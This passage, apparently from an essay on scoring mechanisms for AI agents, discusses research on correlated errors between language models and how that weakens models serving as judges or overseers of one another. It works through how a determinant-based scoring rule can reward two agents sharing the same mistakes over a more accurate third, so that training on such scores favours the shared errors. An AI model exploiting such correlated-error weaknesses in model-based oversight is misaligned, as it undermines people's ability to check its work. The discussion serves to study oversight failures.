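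*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and for more accurate models. This suggests that replacing weak participants with stronger ones could make their errors less independent, although part of the effect may be harmless, because accurate models may both choose a wrong option that is nearly right. The paper warns that correlated errors affect the use of language models as judges, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes a similar argument.

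*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made little difference. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. If three forecasters make errors of the same typical size, averaging their forecasts reduces the expected squared error by about 15% at a correlation of 0.77, the average for these models, and by about 53% at 0.2, the middle of the range for people.

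Forecasting probably overstates how much models' errors correlate. An event that nobody could have foreseen surprises every forecaster in the same direction, so even ideal forecasters would have correlated errors. The correlation could be lower on questions with settled answers, where this doesn't happen.

Under the determinant mechanism, two agents who made identical mistakes could outscore a more accurate third. When an expert sets the payments, the mistakes need to overlap only a little. If two agents are each right 80% of the time and a third is right 90% of the time, at even odds, all three score 0.35 bits when the correlation between the first two's errors is 0.19. At a correlation of 0.77, the first two score 0.79 bits each and the third still scores 0.35, so training on these scores would favour the shared mistakes.

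Choosing participants from different developers should help, given the findings about models from the same company, but GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini already come from three developers.
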